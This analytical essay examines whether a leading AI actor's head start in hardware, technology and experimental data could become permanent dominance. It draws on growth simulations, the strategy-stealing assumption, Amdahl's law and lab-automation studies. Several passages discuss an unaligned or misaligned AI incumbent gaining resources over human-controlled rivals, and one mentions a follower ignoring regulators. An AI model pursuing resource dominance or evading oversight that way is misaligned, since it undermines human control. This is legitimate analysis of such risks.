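The leader and follower converged in about 20 percent of runs. In 2,024 runs, or about half, the leader's income reached 100 times the follower's. The remaining runs diverged without reaching that ratio, and in these the leader was on average only about 30 percent richer after 20 years.

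A longer head start hardly changed the share of runs that converged, but with fast capital movement, the share reaching a 100-fold gap rose from 46 percent for a three-month head start to 62 percent for two years. Both results follow from the equations, which are linear except where hardware becomes scarce. In a linear system, the coefficients determine whether a gap grows, and the starting lead determines how large it is at a given time. The model therefore offers little support for the claim that a long enough head start makes a lead permanent by itself.

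Of the runs with a 100-fold gap, 96 percent had a positive value of a, meaning that better technology helped the leader improve its technology even faster. Another 4 percent reached the gap through a hardware loop, in which higher income bought more hardware, and running more AI on it improved the technology and raised income again. Only two runs reached it through the loop between technology and deployment without scarce hardware.

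Equal intelligence could remove much of the most common cause of extreme dominance, self-reinforcing technology, which has nothing to amplify when the technology gap is zero. If the technology gap x stays at zero and capital moves quickly, the hardware gap cannot grow, because reinvestment is never stronger than decay anywhere in Sytsma's ranges. On these assumptions, the follower would either catch up in hardware or remain behind by a constant ratio.

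But x may not stay at zero. With β at 0.5, a fourfold lead in hardware that the incumbent fully uses starts to reopen the technology gap at a pace that would make it twofold in a year. Whether the gaps then keep growing depends on the whole loop. When hardware is scarce, capital moves quickly and a is negative, they grow if

β·μ > a·(c + μ)

With a = −0.15, c = −0.20 and μ = 0.05, the right-hand side is 0.0225, so the leads grow if β is above 0.45 and fade if it is below. For an AI incumbent, the corresponding question is how much it learns from its larger plant that an equally intelligent follower cannot work out from less data.

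Intelligence parity also would not necessarily make x zero. Sytsma defines x broadly enough to include production methods, and two years of experiments might give an incumbent better methods even if its rival reasons just as well. The model never imposes parity. In its runs, all three gaps start in the leader's favor, and the follower catches up in technology only if the coefficients allow it.

The shares of runs are not probabilities either. Sytsma chose the ranges to cover many possibilities, and uniform draws treat every value in a range as equally likely. The range for a extends further above zero than below it, so about 2,500 of the 4,000 runs should have had self-reinforcing technology. Roughly 78 percent of those ended in a 100-fold gap, compared with about 5 percent of the other 1,500, so a different range for a would change the overall results a good deal.

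Sytsma sets the upper limit for a at 0.5. AI software currently improves by about 1.4 logarithmic units a year, and automated research might make this four times as fast, adding 4.2 units a year. Sytsma assumes that half of software progress matters for technology in general and that a quarter of the leader's gain remains after copying, which gives 0.53 before rounding. If only a tenth remained, the result would be 0.21. At parity, the follower would have automated research of its own, so this calculation would no longer apply in the same form.

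Sytsma also tested what happens if the follower acts against the leader once the income gap reaches fivefold. A medium-strength package of measures to slow the leader's technology and hardware growth prevented a 100-fold gap in 6 percent of the cases with self-reinforcing technology and in 68 percent of the others. In the model, a lead that depends on accumulated hardware was much easier to contain, though Sytsma chose how effective the measures would be.

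### Equal ability and unequal resources

The growth models leave out most of what rivals might do to each other. *The strategy-stealing assumption* (Christiano, 2019) considers contests in which each side may use any strategy. The assumption is that for any strategy an unaligned AI could use to influence the long-run future, a group of humans with similar resources could use an analogous one and gain about as much influence. If so, equally capable actors roughly keep their initial shares of resources.

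Christiano illustrates the idea with an argument by the researcher Jessica Taylor. Suppose an unaligned AI controls 1 percent of the world's resources and humans control the rest. The humans can be treated as 99 groups, each with the same resources as the AI and equally good at acquiring influence. By symmetry, each group should end up with as much as the AI, so humans together should keep about 99 percent.

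In the two-year case, the incumbent has four factories and the follower has one. The incumbent can run its factories as four units that each do whatever the follower does, and so expect to keep about four-fifths of the total. The follower is less assured of keeping its fifth, because the incumbent can also pool the four units' output or use them to attack together. If growth is hyperbolic, a large stock also grows faster than the same stock split into parts, so the follower cannot get the same result by copying the incumbent's strategy on a smaller scale. Equal intelligence alone therefore gives the follower no reason to expect its share to rise.

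Christiano presented the assumption as a premise for other arguments and listed many ways it could fail. A comment on the post, *Categorising the ways that the strategy-stealing assumption can fail*, groups several of them as cases where some goals are easier to pursue than others. It's easier to build AI systems and institutions for goals when success is easy to check, and easier for a coalition to cooperate on simple goals. Some people's values require humans to survive and decide later how to use their resources, which gives an opponent something fragile to attack. Values that are easy to argue for may spread further than others.

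Taylor's argument assumes a zero-sum contest, and other exceptions arise because the actual contest is not zero-sum. A party that threatens to destroy something valuable may get concessions out of proportion to its resources. People may also fail to use the strategies open to them. In the discussion of the post, Christiano worried that some would hand their resources to an unaligned AI because it seemed a good idea at the time. Some people may care less about the distant future. Christiano expected them to lose influence once because of this, without changing the later contest, but Wei Dai objected that even a single loss could forfeit much of the future's value.

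Most of these exceptions come from differences in what the two sides want and whom they must protect, so equal intelligence would not remove them. A follower that has to keep a population safe and remain under human control might fall behind a misaligned incumbent even if both had the same number of factories. An incumbent with these obligations would have the same weaknesses.

### What remains at the ceiling

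A lead in knowledge disappears once both sides reach technological maturity. A lead in physical plant also disappears if each side has room to build as much as it can use. In the table, when each side has its own ceiling, the ratio of leader to follower falls to 1.06 after ten years.

The result changes if both sides draw on the same limited supply of land or energy. Suppose there is room for only 100 factories in total, and as the space fills up, both sides' growth rates fall by the same proportion. If they would otherwise grow exponentially, their percentage growth rates stay equal, so the ratio stays at four and they end with 80 and 20 factories. With hyperbolic growth, the incumbent pulls away before the space runs out, and they end with about 98.7 and 1.3.

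Davidson makes a similar argument about space. Less than a billionth of the sun's energy reaches the Earth, so whoever captures the rest would control far more energy than everyone on the planet uses now. A country that produced 90 percent of world output because it had better technology would eventually lose that lead as others reached the same technological limits. If it had already claimed 90 percent of the solar system's resources, it could keep its advantage after they caught up.

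This would work only if the claims lasted. An owner could sell or share its territory, and rivals might refuse to recognise a claim that the owner could not defend. Davidson also leaves open whether a country with 60 percent of world output would get 60 percent of space resources or, by arriving first, more than 90 percent. If arriving first had that effect, a short time lead could decide how the resources were divided even if the two sides had nearly equal numbers of factories.

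## Models and arguments about how far intelligence replaces physical tests

A follower without the incumbent's test results has to repeat the tests, find quicker ones or work out the answers by reasoning. A formula from computer engineering gives a first estimate of how much faster thinking can help. Amdahl's law gives the gain from speeding up only part of a job. If a fraction f of the work goes S times as fast and the rest takes as long as before, the whole job speeds up by

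1 / (1 − f + f/S)

Under Amdahl's law, speeding up a fraction f of the work can make the whole at most 1/(1 − f) times as fast, however much faster that fraction becomes. Duraisamy (2025), in *AI, Bottlenecks and Reality*, applies the law to scientific research. Making 40 percent of the work 90 times as fast speeds up the whole by only about 65 percent.

Suppose each of the incumbent's 24 monthly rounds took 20 days of design and analysis and 10 days in the furnace. A follower that thinks 100 times as fast needs 10.2 days a round and finishes all 24 in about eight months. Thinking infinitely fast would save it only another five days. But if the incumbent also thought 100 times as fast during its two-year head start, it would have completed about 71 rounds, and the follower would need the full two years to repeat them.

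The law assumes that the slow part stays the same, which is why Duraisamy calls this analysis simplistic. *The Novelty Bottleneck* (Liang, 2026) mentions a counterpoint, Gustafson's law, which describes doing more work in the same time instead of finishing a fixed job sooner. A follower could apply this by testing more alloys in each firing, though each firing would still take ten days.

### What limits a very intelligent researcher

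Amdahl's law does not specify which parts of research stay slow. In *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024), Dario Amodei, a former biologist who runs the AI company Anthropic, lists five limits on what intelligence can do. One is the speed of the outside world, since cells and animals develop at their own pace and many experiments build on earlier ones. Another is missing data. Particle physicists, for example, have plenty of theories but too few accelerator results to choose between them. The other three are chaotic systems that nobody can predict far ahead, human constraints such as laws and habits, and the laws of physics.

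Only waiting time and the need for data clearly favour an incumbent, which has already done the waiting and holds the data. Chaos limits the incumbent and its rivals equally, and makes the incumbent's extra data less useful. The laws of physics eventually stop both at the same point. Human constraints could help either side, depending on who already has permission to build and test.

Amodei expects intelligence to find ways around many of these limits over time, for example by learning from cell cultures what now takes experiments on live animals. He guesses that powerful AI could make 50 to 100 years of biological progress in 5 to 10 years, mainly because he thinks a small number of discoveries drive much of the progress in biology and scientists could have made many of them sooner. For example, biologists knew about CRISPR, a part of the bacterial immune system, from the 1980s, but took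 another 25 years to turn it into a gene-editing tool.

Amodei is open to 1,000 years of progress in 5 to 10 years, but very sceptical of 100 years in one year. This makes sense if many projects can run in parallel but each needs a few rounds of slow experiments. For a follower, those rounds may matter more than the overall speed-up, because the incumbent has already completed them.

Some of the delay in today's experiments comes from regulation rather than physical limits. The mRNA vaccines against COVID took nine months to be approved, and Amodei thinks about two months would have been enough. If so, a follower that could persuade or ignore regulators would face a much shorter minimum delay than medical history suggests.

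### Choosing the right test

Hendrik Luuk, a researcher at the drug company Pfizer, modelled the case where intelligence can choose tests but cannot shorten them. In *AI Governance Should Prioritize Control and Knowledge Boundaries Over Limiting Intelligence*, an agent searches a pool of hypotheses, most of them duds. Its intelligence is a number β between 0 and 1. With probability β it picks the best hypothesis available, and otherwise it picks at random. If a fraction r of the pool is productive, the chance of a productive pick is

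π(β) = β + (1 − β)r

Each test takes the same time whoever runs it, so the more intelligent agent gains only by wasting fewer tests. Luuk calls its advantage the intelligence multiplier:

M = π(β of the more intelligent agent) / π(β of the less intelligent agent)

If half the hypotheses are productive, an agent with β of 0.9 finds the next productive one 1.7 times as fast as an agent with β of 0.1. If one in twenty is productive, it is 6.2 times as fast. As productive hypotheses become rarer, the multiplier rises toward a limit of 0.9/0.1, or 9.

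Luuk then simulated a search through 100 real hypotheses mixed with 900 duds. The agent already knew a tenth of the real ones and could test some of the others only after confirming the hypotheses they depended on. The table gives the average time, over 100 runs, to make every available gain.

| Agent | β | Digital domain, 1 unit per test | Physical domain, 100 units per test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Almost random | 0.0009 | 814 | 80,626 |
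| Naive | 0.009 | 575 | 54,272 |
| Regular | 0.1 | 90.3 | 8,753 |
| Superintelligent | 0.9 | 10.5 | 979 |
| Perfect chooser | 1 | 9.4 | 902 |

The perfect chooser is the oracle described earlier, and its 902 units amount to about nine tests. The superintelligent agent needs less than one test more than the oracle, so further intelligence could save almost nothing. This follows from how Luuk defines intelligence, since the agent can only choose from a list of tests, not invent better ones.

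When the two agents are equally intelligent, they have the same β and the multiplier is 1. If the incumbent has finished this search and keeps the results secret, the follower needs about as many tests and as much time as the incumbent would need to repeat the search now. But if the incumbent took two years to do the search with the regular agent's ability, a superintelligent follower can repeat it in about 12 weeks.

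The formula also suggests that keeping its failures secret gives an incumbent little protection from an equally intelligent rival. If one hypothesis in twenty is productive, a complete list of the unproductive ones would let a regular agent search almost seven times as fast, but a superintelligent one only about 10 percent faster, because it would already avoid most of them. The incumbent's successes are worth more to the rival, which would otherwise have to confirm each one with a test.

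Luuk describes the fixed test time as the model's strongest assumption. A superintelligent agent might find faster substitutes for a test, or design a single test that checks several hypotheses at once. Luuk replies that someone must first check a new method against the old one, which takes time. But Luuk accepts that later tests could then be much faster, and that the simulation leaves this out.

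The floor of nine tests also depends on testing one hypothesis at a time. If the nine tests fell into three groups that had to run in order, but the tests within each group could run at the same time, a follower with three laboratories could finish in 300 units. Luuk argues that running tests in parallel often can't shorten the ones that matter most, such as long trials or tests that need earlier results. That seems right for a long trial, but it means the floor depends on how many tests must run one after another, not on the total number of tests.

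Luuk expects that more informative tests would make little difference, because the perfect chooser already runs close to the smallest possible number of tests. This argument is less convincing. The chooser needs nine tests because each one settles a single hypothesis. If each settled three, it might need only three.

### Adding more researchers

A follower might try to catch up by running millions of copies of its AI. In *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* (2026), Phil Trammell, an economist at the research organisation Epoch AI, argues that more copies help only as far as researchers can divide the work and combine the results. Trammell calls the means of doing this parallelization technology. In the paper's model, useful research effort is the smaller of the available effort and the amount this technology can absorb.

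Trammell gives the example of doubling a robot factory's productivity. No number of today's engineers could do it in ten minutes, because they would have to find, install and test improvements, probably several times over. An accurate simulator of the production line would let them test many changes side by side. Better tools can therefore raise the limit on how fast the factory improves.

Once AI has taken over research, growth depends on how fast the limit rises. If the limit rises at least as fast as research effort, growth explodes as it does in standard models. If it rises more slowly than effort but faster than technology in general, growth still explodes, but more slowly. If it rises only fast enough to sustain exponential growth, automation may raise the growth rate without making it rise indefinitely. If each side's growth depends on its own technology, the ratio of the incumbent's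 technology to its rival's increases in the two explosive cases and stays constant in the exponential one.

Two sides with equally capable AI may still differ in how many copies they can usefully run. An incumbent with two years of factory records can probably build a better simulator, which would let it put more copies to work. The follower's extra copies would have less to do, and they might all make the same mistakes. Trammell suggests that a hundred Einsteins might have taken longer to advance quantum mechanics than one Einstein and one Bohr.

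Jones (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Research and Development*, models research spending with bottlenecks. A parameter, θ, sets how strongly the weakest tasks hold back the rest. At θ = −1, overall progress is the harmonic mean of the tasks' outputs, as in Amdahl's law. Jones cites an estimate of about −1 for the median scientific field, though it comes from differences between people on research teams, not between machines.

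About a third of research spending goes on things other than labour. Jones calculates that research would go 2.25 times as fast if machines became infinitely productive at everything this third pays for. Amdahl's law gives only 1.5 for the same third. Jones's figure is higher because the laboratory can spend the money it saves on the remaining tasks, which then also go 1.5 times as fast. If AI could do only half of the machine tasks, and microscopes and particle accelerators stayed as they are, research would go 1.44 times as fast.

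The gains are much larger if AI also takes over human tasks. If machines, including laboratory equipment, became infinitely productive, automating a quarter of human research tasks would speed up progress at most fourfold, and automating 90 percent at most 225-fold. If everything became free except the experimental equipment that now takes a sixth of the budget, the same arithmetic gives a limit of 36-fold. This assumes that more money buys faster experiments. If the last sixth is instead time spent waiting, for example for a coating to corrode, more money can't shorten it, and the limit is sixfold.

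Bottlenecks matter less if AI keeps taking over more tasks. *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) simulates an economy that fully automates software research and 5 percent of tasks in other sectors. Growth becomes explosive within six years, and bottlenecks do not prevent this if automation spreads quickly enough. But this result is about the whole economy, and a follower could still be waiting for one particular test while the economy grew explosively.

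In Jones's model, if an incumbent and a follower have equal AI, it speeds up their research by the same factor, so it doesn't change their relative progress. Each side's progress is then proportional to its research budget. The follower can make up for a smaller stock of results by outspending the incumbent, as long as money can speed up the tests it lacks.

### Getting by with fewer or faster tests

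In *Won't AIs be limited by their ability to design and run experiments?*, part of the online supplement to their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue that people overestimate how much experiments would slow an AI down. They accept the logic of Amdahl's law and illustrate it with a shopping trip of two hours on horseback and one hour in the shop. A car ten times as fast as the horse cuts the trip only to 72 minutes, because the hour in the shop stays the same. But they argue that a good enough thinker can also shorten the time spent on experiments, which corresponds to the hour in the shop, and they describe several ways to do it.

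One way to replace physical tests is to think harder about existing data. General relativity explained an oddity in Mercury's orbit that Newton's theory did not, so careful thinkers could tell it was right before astronomers tested it during the solar eclipse of 1919. Yudkowsky and Soares see the rule of counting only new observations as a crutch for scientists prone to hindsight bias and cheating. Luuk gives the opposite example of the Higgs boson, which physicists predicted in 1964 and detected only in 2012. Astronomers had measured Mercury's orbit long before Einstein, so the data already existed, but physicists had to build a new accelerator to find the boson.

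Reusing old data reduces the number of tests but doesn't shorten any of them, so it is compatible with Luuk's fixed test time. It helps whoever has the data. Einstein could use measurements of Mercury's orbit because astronomers had published them, but an incumbent might keep its furnace logs private.

Sometimes a faster test is as reliable as the slow one. Suppose a coating has to survive 26 weeks in seawater, and the follower needs four rounds of testing, one after another. Four rounds in seawater take two years. If two weeks in a hot salt bath gives the same result, the follower can check the bath against seawater during the first round and use it for the other three, finishing in 32 weeks. If published corrosion records are enough to check the bath, all four rounds take eight weeks. Luuk is right that a new test has to be checked, but the follower only has to check it once.

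Many quick, unreliable tests can also replace one slow, reliable one. If each quick test gives the right answer 70 percent of the time and their errors are independent, the majority result of 15 tests is right 95 percent of the time, and all 15 can run at once. This fails if the tests share an error. For example, if the salt bath sets off a chemical reaction that never happens in the sea, all 15 tests will give the same wrong answer.

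Yudkowsky and Soares also suggest running many tests together and untangling the results afterwards, which makes sense when analysis takes little time or effort. Suppose one of 256 ingredients ruins any batch that contains it. Testing half the ingredients, then half of the remaining suspects, and so on, finds it in eight rounds. The follower can find it in one round by giving each ingredient a different eight-digit binary number and testing eight batches at once, one for each digit, with each batch containing every ingredient that has a 1 in that position. The ruined batches show which digits of the bad ingredient's number are 1. Each test takes as long as before, but the serial depth falls from eight to one. If ingredients spoil a batch only in certain combinations, the follower needs a more complicated design and probably more than one round.

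Test time may not be fixed if an AI can build faster equipment. Yudkowsky and Soares wonder whether an AI could order one bacterium that makes all the drugs it wants to test, or one that responds to radio signals, so that the AI no longer has to wait for human technicians. They don't show that anyone could build either soon. They also point out that a civilisation with space flight could have tested relativity in less than a day by comparing clocks on satellites. This example partly supports the case for an incumbent advantage, because a follower without rockets would have to build them or pay for a launch to run the same test.

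An AI could also skip a test by designing for every likely answer. Yudkowsky and Soares give the example of the first GPS satellites, which carried one clock setting that allowed for relativity and one that didn't. An AI might build a device that works if any of its ten best guesses is true. This removes the wait for a test result, but it fails if all ten guesses are wrong. It can also become expensive, because three separate unknowns with ten possible answers each give 1,000 combinations, and a single device may not handle them all.

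Two historical comparisons support the general argument. Engineers tinker constantly with software, where mistakes do little harm, but they plan space probes carefully and equip them with instruments that can run experiments nobody has thought of yet. The Human Genome Project, which set out to read all human DNA in 15 years, finished two years early, and researchers mapped most of the genome in the last two years with better methods and machines. The project itself gained only modestly from these improvements, but a follower that started with the final methods might have needed only a few years, which would make catching up much easier.

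If the incumbent and the follower have equal intelligence, both can use any method that depends only on good thinking. Such a method helps the incumbent move ahead faster, but it also shortens the time the follower needs to reach the incumbent's present position. If the follower can redo two years of tests in two months, the incumbent's lead in test results is two months, though even a short lead can matter when discovery is that fast. Methods that depend on private records or special equipment speed up the incumbent but may not help the follower.

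### How much thinking makes up for slow experiments

In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, MacAskill and Moorhouse estimate that research effort would have to grow about 1,000-fold to produce a century of technological progress in a decade, if progress depended only on thinking. They raise this to 10,000-fold to make up for the delays caused by physical experiments and equipment. In their conservative scenario, AI research effort grows about ten-million-fold over the decade, which is 1,000 times the growth they estimate is needed.

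"Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion" argues that AI researchers could reuse old data and replace some experiments with simulations. When experiments are scarce, it would also be worth spending the equivalent of millions of years of human thought on designing the best ones. But much of the century of progress that the paper envisions within a decade could come from fields such as mathematics and computer science, where experiments hardly matter. An incumbent's lead in test results lies in fields that depend on experiments, and progress there could remain slow even if the average across all fields speeds up tenfold.

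The tenfold allowance also depends on how thinking and physical work combine. In a supporting calculation, MacAskill and Moorhouse weight thinking at 70 percent and physical inputs at 30 percent, using a formula in which enough thinking can make up for any shortage of equipment. Making progress ten times as fast then takes only about 3.7 times as much thinking as it would if physical inputs did not matter. In Jones's model with θ at −1, leaving the same 30 percent unimproved would limit the speed-up to about 11 times, no matter how much thinking was added.

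MacAskill and Moorhouse also try a version, credited to Trammell, in which extra researchers run out of useful work because experiments must be done in sequence. A ten-million-fold increase in research effort then makes progress only about 13 times as fast as today. They concede that on this assumption the case for a century of progress in a decade is no longer clear, especially since ideas also become harder to find. So their allowance is reasonable if thinking can keep substituting for experiments, but probably too small if long sequences of tests are common.

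DeBardeleben (2026), in *When Scientific Cognition Is No Longer Scarce*, asks what would limit science if AI did nearly all computer-based scientific work better than people. Some fields would have few physical limits. For example, mathematicians working on one problem keep a table of the largest known network for each of 126 combinations of two properties. Its log lists 192 new records between January and early October 2026, affecting 80 of the 126 entries. The burst coincided with AI systems that can propose and check such results without a laboratory, though DeBardeleben does not claim that AI caused all of it.

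DeBardeleben expects measurements to become the scarce resource in physical fields. DeBardeleben accepts that intelligent systems would also get better at choosing and interpreting measurements, but argues that no amount of inference can supply a measurement nobody has made. Accelerators have limited hours, laboratories can make only so many specimens, and some observations cannot be made later if they are missed.

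Researchers still need real measurements to know where they can trust a simulation. DeBardeleben therefore expects well-kept historical data to become more valuable as simulations multiply. This would raise the value of an incumbent's archive just when both sides can simulate almost anything. DeBardeleben also expects records of failed experiments to keep later systems from repeating them, though Luuk's formula suggests that such records help little if an agent can already predict most failures.

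DeBardeleben's employer, Los Alamos National Laboratory, has large experimental facilities and classified records, which gives DeBardeleben some reason to stress their importance. Reasoning cannot recover information that no existing data contain, so the argument is sound to that extent. But it does not show how often a follower would need the missing measurement. A few tests of the follower's own might be enough to find a different battery that works as well.

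### What would settle the disagreement

Part of the disagreement is about how much certainty a builder needs. Luuk counts a hypothesis as knowledge only after a test has confirmed it, while Yudkowsky and Soares would act on a theory that existing evidence supports strongly enough. Experiments can't determine how much risk a builder should accept. A follower that feared for its survival would probably build on weaker evidence than a drug regulator would allow, and would sometimes lose a factory as a result.

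The other disagreements are factual ones about how many rounds of testing remain when reasoning is very good, and how short each round can become. Nobody in this debate denies that reasoning can replace some tests or that other tests take time.

Researchers could measure how far intelligence replaces physical tests by giving AI systems of increasing ability the same problem, such as making a coating that lasts ten years in seawater. Each system would have the same laboratory and starting data, and the researchers would count the rounds of tests and the days it took to reach a set standard. If the number of rounds fell from 24 to 15 and then stayed there even for more able systems, a follower would have to wait for about 15 rounds. If it kept falling to two or three, a two-year lead in experiments could shrink to a few months.

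Trammell proposes a similar trial in software, giving ever larger groups of AI agents a fixed time to make training a small language model more efficient. Jones suggests varying how well AI performs the separate tasks in a research project and measuring the effect on the result, which would give a value of θ for that field. Both would help show where extra thinking stops improving results, but only a trial with physical tests would show how much of the waiting remains.

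To measure the incumbent's advantage, the researchers would run the trial with two equally capable systems and give only one of them the results of earlier experiments. The difference in the time they took would be the lead that those results provide. This lead should be close to zero for problems that can already be solved with public data, and close to the full length of the original tests for problems that can't be solved without the missing measurement.

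## Laboratory evidence on saving and shortening physical tests

In a self-driving laboratory, robots run the experiments and a program chooses each one based on the results so far. Researchers can measure how much the program's choices help by repeating the search with another selection method and comparing how many tests each needs. *Benchmarking Self-Driving Labs* (Adesiji, Wang and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 42 such studies from materials science and chemistry. The median saving in tests was sixfold, with a range from 1.3-fold to 100-fold.

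The programs were usually compared with random choice, and a competent researcher does better than that. In a contest based on recorded data from a chemical reaction, 50 expert chemists got higher yields than the program in the first five tests. The program overtook their average by the fifteenth test, and within 50 tests it found the best conditions, which none of the chemists found. In a simpler search for the best temperature at which to make a material, the program needed ten tests, compared with 13 or 14 for people.

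As in Luuk's model, an equally intelligent follower gains from better choices only if the incumbent's AI was weaker when the incumbent ran its tests. Adesiji and colleagues also found that the program's best result beats random search's by the most at about 10 to 20 tests per variable. The gap then shrinks because random search gradually explores the same options. So an incumbent with a huge archive may have a nearly optimal recipe despite poor early choices, but a follower that chooses tests better could find an equally good one with far fewer tests.

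### Rounds and waiting times

Recent experiments differ greatly in the number of successive rounds and the length of each round. Both matter more to a follower than the total number of tests.

In *A Physical Testbed for Self-Driving Laboratories*, Qin, Wu and colleagues (2026) had a robot mix food dyes with water to match a target colour, one mixture at a time. They compared Anthropic's language model Claude Opus 5 with Bayesian optimisation, a standard method that uses a statistical model fitted to past results to choose the most promising next test. In *Using a GPT-5-driven autonomous lab to optimize the cost and titer*, Smith, Wong and colleagues used OpenAI's GPT-5 to design mixtures for making a protein outside living cells. The biotechnology company Ginkgo Bioworks tested the mixtures in its automated laboratory. In *A generalized platform for artificial intelligence-powered autonomous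 enzyme engineering*, Singh, Lane and colleagues used machine learning and robots to improve two enzymes by changing their amino acids.

| Experiment | Tests | Successive rounds | Time per round | Comparison | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dye matching, Qin and colleagues | 48 per run | 48 | 5 minutes | Bayesian optimisation | Claude matched the three targets after 10, 23 and 11 tests; Bayesian optimisation took 21 and 34 and missed the third |
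| Protein production, Smith and colleagues | About 29,500 mixtures | 6 | About a month | Best published recipe | $422 per gram of protein, against $698 |
| Enzyme improvement, Singh and colleagues | 446 and 448 variants | 4 | About a week | Original enzymes | Activity rose about 16-fold and 26-fold |

In the dye experiment, Claude needed 11 fewer tests than Bayesian optimisation on each of the first two targets, which saved less than an hour of robot time. Some of the difference came from how the searches began. Bayesian optimisation started with 12 random mixtures, while Claude started with equal parts of all four liquids and then each liquid alone. Qin and colleagues ran each method only once per target, so chance may also explain some of the difference.

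The researchers did not tell Claude that the problem involved dyes, and they withheld the data from earlier runs to make the comparison fair. Those data are a tiny version of an incumbent's archive. Once a system has measured how these dyes mix, it could probably match a new colour in a few tests, while an equally intelligent rival without the data would have to start by measuring the dyes.

The protein experiment can't show how many tests GPT-5 saved, because nobody ran a parallel search with tests chosen at random or by people. Between the third and fourth rounds, Ginkgo's staff improved the cell extract and the DNA used in the reactions. From the fourth round, they also gave GPT-5 internet access and the paper describing the best published recipe. Costs then fell and yields rose, but it isn't clear how much each change contributed because they were all introduced at about the same time.

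GPT-5 proposed several important ingredients of the rival recipe, including ribose and potassium phosphate, before it had the paper. A follower could likewise work out part of an incumbent's recipe from general knowledge, but it would still need tests to find the right quantities. In the sixth and last round, for example, mixtures with 5 to 10 millimoles per litre of potassium phosphate gave strong yields, while those with more than 25 gave almost nothing.

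Each mixture normally incubated for 20 hours, so six rounds of incubation took about five days, but the whole programme took six months. The staff spent some of the remaining time fixing inaccurate pipetting, finding new ingredients and improving the extract. The last three rounds took only two months. OpenAI's *GPT‑5 lowers the cost of cell-free protein synthesis* (2026) describes iteration as the bottleneck in much of life science. In this case, very little of the delay was a minimum time that could not be shortened. A follower starting with the final equipment and materials could probably have run the six rounds in a few weeks.

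Fast, small-scale tests can also mislead. The cheapest recipe made about 3 grams of protein per litre in small tubes, but only a tenth as much in the plates where GPT-5's mixtures were first tested, probably because less oxygen reached the liquid. Of 12 other proteins tried with another of the best recipes, only six were produced in clearly visible amounts. An incumbent that changed its product or equipment would therefore have to redo some of its work, and that part of its archive would give it less of an advantage over a follower.

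The enzyme experiment shows why some rounds are hard to avoid. Singh and colleagues first tested 180 single changes to each enzyme, then used the results to choose combinations, adding one change per round. They reached four-change variants in four rounds, with fewer than 450 tests. Reaching the same variants in one round without guidance would have required testing about 42 million combinations.

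Singh and colleagues' model also did better than the natural next step for one enzyme, which was to build on the best pair of changes found by the end of the second round. They tested 36 variants built this way, and only 4 were significantly better than the best single change, compared with 74 of the 90 variants that the model ranked highest. Yet the model's predictions agreed poorly with the measured activities overall. The model could pick a promising batch, but the researchers still had to test the batch to find the best variants.

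### A comparison with human experts

*TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) made a more demanding comparison with people, using experiments run entirely on a computer. The study gave AI models and 24 human experts eight AI research problems, such as choosing training data or training a small language model. The person or model being tested designed each experiment and interpreted the result, while a separate AI agent wrote the code. Each attempt had up to 40 hours on a single Nvidia H100 AI chip and ran one experiment at a time.

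Jaffe and Sherburn measured how much computing time each model needed to match the score of the best human attempt. Claude Opus 5.5 was 2.3 times as efficient as the human expert, with a 95 percent confidence interval from 1.15 to 4.37. At 2.3 times, it would need about 17 hours to reach a score that took the expert 40. Because the experiments ran one after another, this efficiency shortens the wait for results, which more chips alone would not do.

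The result may not carry over to a chemistry laboratory, where feedback is slower and noisier. Each TasteVal problem came with a reliable score that usually took less than ten minutes to compute. When Jaffe and Sherburn hid the scoring method on four problems, the efficiency of the two models they tested fell by about half, although four problems were too few to make the drop statistically significant. A coating that has to last ten years has no such score until someone finds a faster test that reliably predicts its durability.

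Having Claude Opus 5.0 think more between experiments made it about 1.4 times as efficient and cost 53 percent more, but the uncertainty was large enough to include no gain. In a separate test, models predicted the scores of experiments before seeing the results. Since GPT-4 Turbo, an OpenAI model from 2023, the best predictions have closed about half the gap between a crude guess and the limit set by random variation. A system that can predict a result well enough doesn't need to run the experiment, so better predictions would reduce the number of tests a follower has to repeat.

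TasteVal is most relevant to how good the incumbent's early experiments were. OpenAI's o1, a model from 2024, had an efficiency of 0.07 on the same scale, about 1/33 of Opus 5.5's. If the difference were similar in physical research, an incumbent that started with a system like o1 would have wasted most of its early tests, and a modern follower could skip them.

### What an archive can replace

Predicting results from old measurements can save far more tests than choosing new tests better. The best-known example is AlphaFold, a Google DeepMind system that predicts a protein's three-dimensional shape from its amino acid sequence. Laboratories had been measuring such shapes since the 1950s (Kovalevskiy, Mateos-Garcia and Tunyasuvunakool, 2024, *AlphaFold two years on*). DeepMind trained AlphaFold on the results, which scientists had deposited in a public archive, the Protein Data Bank.

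*FAIR data for optical tweezers experiments* reports that the archive holds about 200,000 structures and AlphaFold's database more than 200 million predictions, or about a thousand predictions for every measured structure. The archive held somewhat fewer structures when DeepMind trained AlphaFold. Running the archive costs about $5 million a year, but measuring its structures would have cost $20 billion at an assumed $100,000 each.

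Progress depended on data as well as better algorithms. Researchers had been applying machine learning to proteins for about three decades, and *Structural Biology in the AlphaFold Era* credits the growth of the archive with making the more ambitious methods possible. If one company had made all these measurements and kept them secret, a rival with equally good researchers would have lacked the training data and could not have measured 200,000 structures quickly. The rival might have needed fewer structures if it could learn more from each, so an archive gives a smaller lead than its size implies.

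In reality, sharing removed most of this advantage. Journals and funding agencies required scientists to deposit their structures as a condition of publication or funding. Other groups used the public data to build competing systems, including ESMFold and RoseTTAFold. DeepMind also shares its predictions, and *AlphaFold Protein Structure Database 2025* reports about 4.5 million users. DeepMind had an early lead in method but no exclusive access to the measurements. An AI incumbent running private laboratories would not have to share its measurements unless a government required it.

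Even a very large archive leaves gaps. *A practical guide to FAIR data management* reports that AlphaFold does poorly on orphan proteins, which have no known relatives, and on antibodies, which vary a great deal. Knowing a protein's shape is also not enough to determine how well it works. Singh and colleagues used AlphaFold to predict the structure of the second enzyme they improved, because nobody had measured it. They still had to make and test 448 variants to find the better ones.

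The public record also lacks much of what laboratories know. *Agentic AI Scientists Are Not Built For Autonomous Scientific Discovery* (Bisht, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) argues that journals favour successes, so AI systems trained on published papers learn little about failed experiments. Papers also leave out craft knowledge, such as which published recipes work only after an undocumented adjustment. The paper cites a 2016 experiment in which a model trained on unpublished failures was better than experienced chemists at choosing conditions for making new crystals.

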